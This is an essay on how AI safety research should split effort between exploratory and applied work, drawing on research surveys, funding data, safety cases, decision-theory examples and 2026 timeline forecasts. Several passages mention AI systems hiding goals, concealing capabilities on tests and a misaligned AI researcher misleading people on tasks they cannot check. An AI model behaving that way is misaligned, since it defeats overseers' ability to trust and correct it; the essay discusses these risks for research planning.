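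*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a different complaint, based on a comparison of five AI companies with six American universities. It sorts their 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025, into eight subjects, such as alignment, testing, and ethics and bias. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of the testing concerned models before their release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers.

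Strauss and colleagues conclude that company research is too remote from the way people use AI. Richard Ngo made nearly the opposite complaint about AI safety, that too much of it was engineering and too little was science. Both criticisms could apply to the same paper, such as one on a new way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who wants a theory of intelligence would consider it applied work, while someone who wants to know how chatbots affect teenagers would consider it laboratory work.

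This evidence is incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they missed papers that used other words. Their figures for companies' influence apparently leave out OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

Companies also withhold some research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff closely checking drafts for unflattering implications. He says this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they may not be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive he describes is plausible, and it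 would push researchers away from awkward findings, which are as likely to come from applied work as from open-ended work.

### How the three labs compare

Anthropic has the broadest list of safety teams. Some work on interpretability, control and safeguards, while others stress-test its alignment methods, shape its models' character, study the models' psychology and consider their welfare. Google DeepMind has published a single agenda for the safety of human-level AI. Its teams work on helping people supervise AI systems, interpretability, automating alignment research, assessing risks and preventing loss of control.

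OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in late 2025, according to a review by Arb Research, and had named no successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning AI much more capable than people. It did have teams for alignment, interpretability, robustness and preparedness, and was about to add one for misalignment. The lack of an agenda may matter less than it seems. The review quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers work on what they want. Leo Gao's long-term work on sparse circuits fits that description, though Altman has reasons to overstate his staff's freedom.

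The clearest change since the 2024 survey is in control, which went from no papers to a named team at Anthropic and a place in Google DeepMind's work on loss of control. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also shifted towards usable results, while Anthropic kept developing general tools for reading a model's activations. Safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared.

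### What one label can do to the totals

Arb Research sorts projects by method and aim, Strauss and colleagues by subject, and Silva by subject and type of evidence. None of these counts records whether the researchers had to specify a practical result before they started, which is the difference between exploratory and applied research.

*Pragmatic interpretability*, a web entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 people work in that area and lists Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden goal among the area's outputs. The full review gives the same range and the same ten names under "other interpretability", so adding the two estimates to get 60 to 120 people may count everyone twice.

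The exercise could also count as work on model organisms, since the researchers built a misbehaving model for it. If it had been one of the 19 interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' survey, reclassifying it that way would have barely changed interpretability's share but doubled the number of papers on model organisms, from one to two.

It is also hard to say whether the exercise was exploratory. The teams had a definite target, which suggests applied work, but they could try anything, and the goal was to learn whether such a search is possible. Calling pragmatic interpretability applied moves 30 to 60 people out of the exploratory category, about as many as the high estimate for all eight areas of theory. A funder asking whether exploration gets a fair share could therefore reach either answer, depending on how they label this work.

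### What outside funders pay for

AI companies pay for most of the largest research areas. The best-documented outside funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to much more powerful AI. This total covers more than technical research, and the recipients include non-profits, universities and individuals. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder and paid for Arb Research's review, so two of the more informative accounts of the field were produced with money from an organisation they describe.

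In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, an average of about $1.9 million per area. A call like this is a mild form of problem pressure, because the funder lists the subjects but researchers propose the projects. If Kyle Myers's findings about American health research apply here, the call mostly attracted people whose work was already close to a listed area.

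A funder that works from a list of topics can still support theory. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda and of guaranteed-safe AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds both. ARIA's interest in guaranteed-safe AI is close to Stokes's use-inspired basic research. The practical aim is an AI system whose code or plans come with a calculated guarantee, but reaching it would take new mathematics for describing the world and what counts as safe in it. CIFAR, which kept neural network researchers together when few others would, is also among the backers.

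The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds both practical and theoretical work. It pays for tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers, and for proofs about whether a method of supervising AI would work given unlimited data and computing power. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports tools that use AI to explain other AI systems. It also backs Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

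A small grant can start a line of research that companies then take up. Researchers at the non-profit Truthful AI and elsewhere found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Arb Research estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided over $1 million for work on this effect. By late 2025, between 10 and 50 people were studying it, and OpenAI had published research on what happens inside the affected models. This example was chosen after it had succeeded, so it shows only that a small grant can lead to research at companies.

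Donors can also narrow a field without meaning to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more lighthearted reasons why academics joined in: "There is free pizza", students need advisors, and funders need people to give grants to.

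The amount of outside money that goes to theory is unknown. Arb Research does not add up public funding, and we cannot learn from a backer's name how much it gave, for how long, or whether the researcher could change direction. Those terms may matter more than the topic. The Howard Hughes scientists did unusually original work with long appointments and the freedom to switch projects. A grant for "theory" that requires a set result within a year gives a researcher neither the time nor the freedom they had.

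### Can safety cases connect theory with practice?

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed aiming basic research at safety cases, as a way to tie it to a practical need without giving it a short deadline. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

Their model is nuclear power. American regulators expect the designer of a new reactor to show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. If 100 reactors only just met that limit, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century. Engineers estimate the chance by listing the ways an accident could start, tracing the failures that would have to follow, and calculating how likely each sequence is. They can do this because physicists understand what happens inside a reactor.

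Nobody can yet do the same for a very capable AI system. Suppose a company wants to argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous virus:

1. The claim is that the model lacks the ability.
2. The evidence is that it failed a set of difficult tests.
3. The argument assumes that the model was trying to pass.
4. To defend that assumption, someone has to know how to tell inability from concealment.

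The last step is a basic research problem, and the safety case shows why it matters and where the answer would fit. Under this proposal, applied researchers would build the tests, basic researchers would work on the assumptions behind them, and officials would decide how strong the argument must be. They would not need to share a paradigm. The proposal borrows the historian Peter Galison's idea of a "trading zone", where groups with different methods cooperate on one object, as physicists and radio engineers did on wartime radio transmitters.

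*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases and found that the number of studies rose sharply from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute has sketched a safety case based on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The institute also does theoretical research on whether such a process could be proved to work in the limit. Between 5 and 10 people do this kind of research.

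The wartime radio engineers could build a transmitter and see whether it worked, but no complete safety case for a highly capable AI exists, and supporters of the idea call it hypothetical. They have also put off specifying the safety cases that would guide research. Until someone specifies them, almost any theorist can claim to be working towards one, so funders can't use the idea to choose between projects.

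Safety cases could also settle too firmly on one argument. A company with a release date needs an argument that a regulator will accept, and it may get one fastest by choosing claims that existing tests can support. Researchers would then work on the gaps in that argument, whether or not it was right, and theory suggesting that the whole argument is misconceived would have no place in it. The proposal also concedes that much theory is hard for applied researchers to follow and would need people to explain it, and that outsiders from physics or neuroscience might make AI more capable instead of safer.

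AI companies may not wait for the theory anyway. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, argues in a post that they are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon. Arb Research lists the post among work on control.

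## How much exploration makes sense when time is short?

An exploratory project is useful only if people still have time to use its results. Decision theorists describe a trade-off between exploring, which means trying an option of unknown value, and exploiting, which means using the best option found so far. Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 40 minutes, and she hears of a new one that has a one-in-five chance of taking 30 minutes but otherwise takes 50. Trying it once adds an average of 6 minutes to her trip (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If it proves faster, she saves 10 minutes on every later trip, so before she tries it, her expected saving is 2 minutes per later trip. She should try the new route only if she will make more than three later trips before changing jobs.

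A research field has more choice than a commuter, because some of its members can explore while the rest carry on with applied work.

### Kitcher's case for spreading bets

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field should often divide its people between approaches even when they all agree which one is best. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays. They all make the sensible choice and use X-rays, but only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure.

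Kitcher supposed that extra people help each method less and less. With n people, a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. If N chemists are available and at most one method can work, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

At the best split, moving one more person either way gains nothing. Suppose there are 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays, p₂ = 0.3 for models, and k = 0.05. The best split is then 57 on X-rays and 43 on models, which gives the community an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone works on X-rays.

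By the same formula, a small group should not divide. With these numbers, 13 or fewer chemists should all use X-rays. Kitcher did not model deadlines, but a deadline would have a similar effect. If progress depends on person-years, 100 chemists with a tenth of the time are in the same position as ten chemists with all of it, and dividing them between methods would waste effort. Kitcher himself made an exception to dividing effort between rival theories when immediate action is very valuable.

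Ambition can produce a reasonable split without a planner. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will leave the crowded method for the less promising one. In the example, 72 chemists settle on the more promising method and 28 on the other, which gives the community an 81 percent chance of success, nearly the best possible.

Individual incentives won't draw researchers to a method that yields almost nothing until a critical mass of people works on it, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help by moving a whole group at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good division depends on institutions as well as individual incentives. A funder who wants a second approach may therefore do better to support one decent-sized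 group than to spread the same money among individuals.

Kitcher's chemists know each method's odds and can recognise the right structure when they see it. A field without a paradigm lacks both advantages. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, which describes later research on the subject, proposes a model in which scientists discover how good an approach is only by trying it. Not knowing the odds is a further reason to explore, but difficulty in recognising success is a reason to explore less, since a discovery that nobody accepts cannot improve anyone's applied work.

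### Which safety work is best done early?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of work on existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term survival) depends on when people do it. The main reason he gave for waiting was that distant problems are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that she studied the wrong danger, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

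Other kinds of work are worth more early:

- Working out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction helps more if it happens before the movement has gone far.
- Skills, influence and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- Recruits can bring in further recruits. Ord thought an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least certain about this reason, and his business examples suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

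He concluded that people should focus on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leave most direct research for later. He relied on a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most prominent researchers gave the same chance by 2050.

That decade is over, and the expected wait is much shorter. A field growing 20 percent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years but only 44 percent larger in two. So recruiting newcomers who need years of training is a much worse use of time than it was in 2014. The argument for waiting until the danger is easier to see has also weakened, because researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

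Ord's scheme puts different kinds of exploratory research in different categories. A project that might show that a whole line of safety work is misconceived counts as course correction, which he would want early. Like the skyscraper, a new theory that other people must develop before anyone can apply it has to be started early or not at all.

### A worked example

The best amount of exploration can depend sharply on how much time is left, as an invented example shows. A field has T years before its work stops mattering. For the first three years, a share x of its people explore while the rest do applied work, which would be worth 1 a year if the whole field did it. Exploration succeeds with probability 0.3√x. If it succeeds, all later applied work is four times as productive. If it fails, the explorers return to ordinary applied work.

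Success adds 3 to each later year's output, so exploration adds an average of 3 × 0.3√x = 0.9√x. For T greater than 3, expected output is

3(1 − x) + (T − 3)(1 + 0.9√x)

An extra explorer costs three years of applied work and slightly raises the chance of a breakthrough. These balance when

√x = 0.15(T − 3)

and x cannot exceed 1.

| Years left (T) | Best share exploring | Expected output with no exploration | Expected output with the best share |
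|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 4.07 |
| 6 | 20% | 6 | 6.61 |
| 8 | 56% | 8 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 13.3 |

When the time available rises from four years to eight, the best share of researchers to assign to exploration rises from almost none to more than half. With four years left, even choosing that share perfectly adds less than 2 percent to expected output.

The three years that exploration takes drive much of this result. If it takes d years instead, with the same odds, the condition becomes

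√x = 0.45(T − d) / d

If exploration takes one year, the formula gives more than 1 for T = 4, so everyone should explore in that year. Expected output rises from 4 to 5.7. How much exploration makes sense depends on the ratio of the time left to the time exploration takes, so a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can't settle it alone.

The square root also makes the first few explorers the most valuable, since a quarter of the field has half the whole field's chance of success. This is why, under the formula, a little exploration is always worthwhile if any time remains afterwards. If the chance were 0.3x instead, nobody should explore until T passes about 6.3 years, and beyond that everyone should. A field that needs a critical mass of explorers might be closer to this all-or-nothing case.

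The example also assumes that people recognise a breakthrough at once, which may be its most doubtful assumption for a field without a paradigm. If they recognised only half of all breakthroughs, the best share for exploration would fall to a quarter of its previous value, from 56 to 14 percent with eight years left. These percentages can't be used to set actual budgets, and nobody knows the real odds or benefit of a breakthrough in AI safety.

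### If applied work is not enough

In the example so far, each unit of applied work makes the future a little safer. Rohin Shah sees modest steps in safety research in roughly this way, but Richard Ngo doubts that people can rely on them.

Suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes at least 5 units of work and that anything less is useless. With four years left, applied work alone can produce only 4. The field now needs a breakthrough, and it needs enough ordinary work to go with it. After a success, the last year yields 4 units, so the first three years must supply at least 1 more:

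3(1 − x) ≥ 1, so x ≤ 2/3

The field should have two-thirds of its people explore, which gives it a 24 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If only 2 percent explore, the share that maximised average output, the chance is less than 5 percent. But if 4 units were enough to prevent the catastrophe, the field could be sure of preventing it by doing only applied work, and any exploration would put that at risk.

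A short timeline favors applied work only if applied work has a decent chance of being enough, so two people who agree on how much time is left can reasonably want very different amounts of exploration. Even if the field badly needs a breakthrough, an approach that would take ten years won't help if only four are left, so not every theorist deserves support.

### How much time is left?

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive changed a great deal during 2026. AI 2027 is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's publisher shortened its forecasts in April, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

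On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

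Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

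If the November forecast is right, a three-year exploratory project that starts in December 2026 will finish about two years after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. A one-year project might finish just in time. But useful safety work could continue after such an AI arrives, and a pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would leave more time for exploration.

A funder should plan for a range of dates rather than a single one. In the worked example with three-year exploration, suppose the field is equally likely to have two years or ten. The best share for exploration is then about 40 percent, compared with 20 percent if the field were certain to have six years, the average of the two. The larger share makes sense despite the 50 percent chance that exploration finishes too late, because exploring loses little in the two-year case and gains a lot in the ten-year one.

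Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that short timelines are the most important ones to influence, which is a reason to lean the other way. If applied work is worth three times as much in the two-year case, the best share in the example drops from 40 to 12 percent. It is hard to say whether short timelines deserve that much extra weight. If AI arrives soon, less preparation will have happened, so one more useful result could matter more, but there may also be less that anyone can do.

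### Should people leave exploration to later AI?

The same AI that brings the deadline closer might speed up exploration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside growing computing power, so researchers would have to improve them roughly two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not speed up, then

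speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in labour)

and labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests a figure of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

If AI made research ten times faster, a year of work would take about five weeks, which makes a strong case for waiting. Google DeepMind already advises researchers to wait for more capable models when today's models allow only very limited proxy tasks. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* hoped that AI could automate much of the work of understanding neural networks, and added that work done now might help prepare for that.

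Some exploration is still worth doing now, even when the field can wait for AI. In the worked example with six years left, suppose that AI is certain to give the field a second attempt after three years. This attempt takes everyone half a year and has an independent 30 percent chance of success. The best share to have exploring now then falls from 20 to 13 percent. It stays above zero because an early breakthrough would be useful for longer, and because two attempts are more likely to succeed than one. If both attempts would fail for the same reason, the second adds less than this calculation assumes.

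A more basic question is whether AI speeds up the right kind of research. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Globaia, which summarises the assessment, adds that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Anthropic's own figures show how fast this is changing. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, and its model Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated how automated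 each kind of task was.

By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The index relies on Claude's judgement of itself and covers model development rather than safety research, so it can't show how soon AI will lead exploratory safety work.

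Conceptual work may be among the last kinds of research that AI speeds up. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily check whether a definition of "hidden goal" captures what people are worried about. Researchers in a field without a paradigm also disagree about which definitions do, so it is hard for them to train an AI on correct answers or judge what it produces. They could end up with many plausible theories and no quick way to choose among them. This objection has limits, since AI can also look for counterexamples, and much of the mathematics inside a theory can be checked.

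In the worked example, eight years are left and exploration takes three, so 56 percent of people should explore. If AI halves the time left without speeding up exploration, the best share drops to 2 percent. If it also halves the time exploration takes, the best share stays at 56 percent. If it shortens exploration by a larger factor than it shortens the time left, the best share rises. That is possible, because a shortage of computers might hold back safety research less than the training of frontier models. IT之家 reports Anthropic's remark that safety research usually needs less computing power.

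Automation also means that a person who leaves applied work to explore gives up less. If AI did three-quarters of the field's applied work regardless of what people chose to do, they would give up much less. With four years left and exploration taking three, the best share of people exploring would rise from 2 to 36 percent. So even if AI doesn't help with concepts, rapid automation of applied work is a reason for people to move to conceptual work, provided they have time to finish.

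The strongest reason not to leave everything to later AI is that people would have to trust its answers. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Such an AI might do honest work on tasks that people can check and mislead them on the rest. So before people hand over the research, they need a way to tell a sound safety argument from a merely convincing one. AI can help them develop it, but they can't rely only on the system they are trying to assess. The case for starting early is strongest for this conceptual work, although nobody has shown that a year or two is enough to do it.
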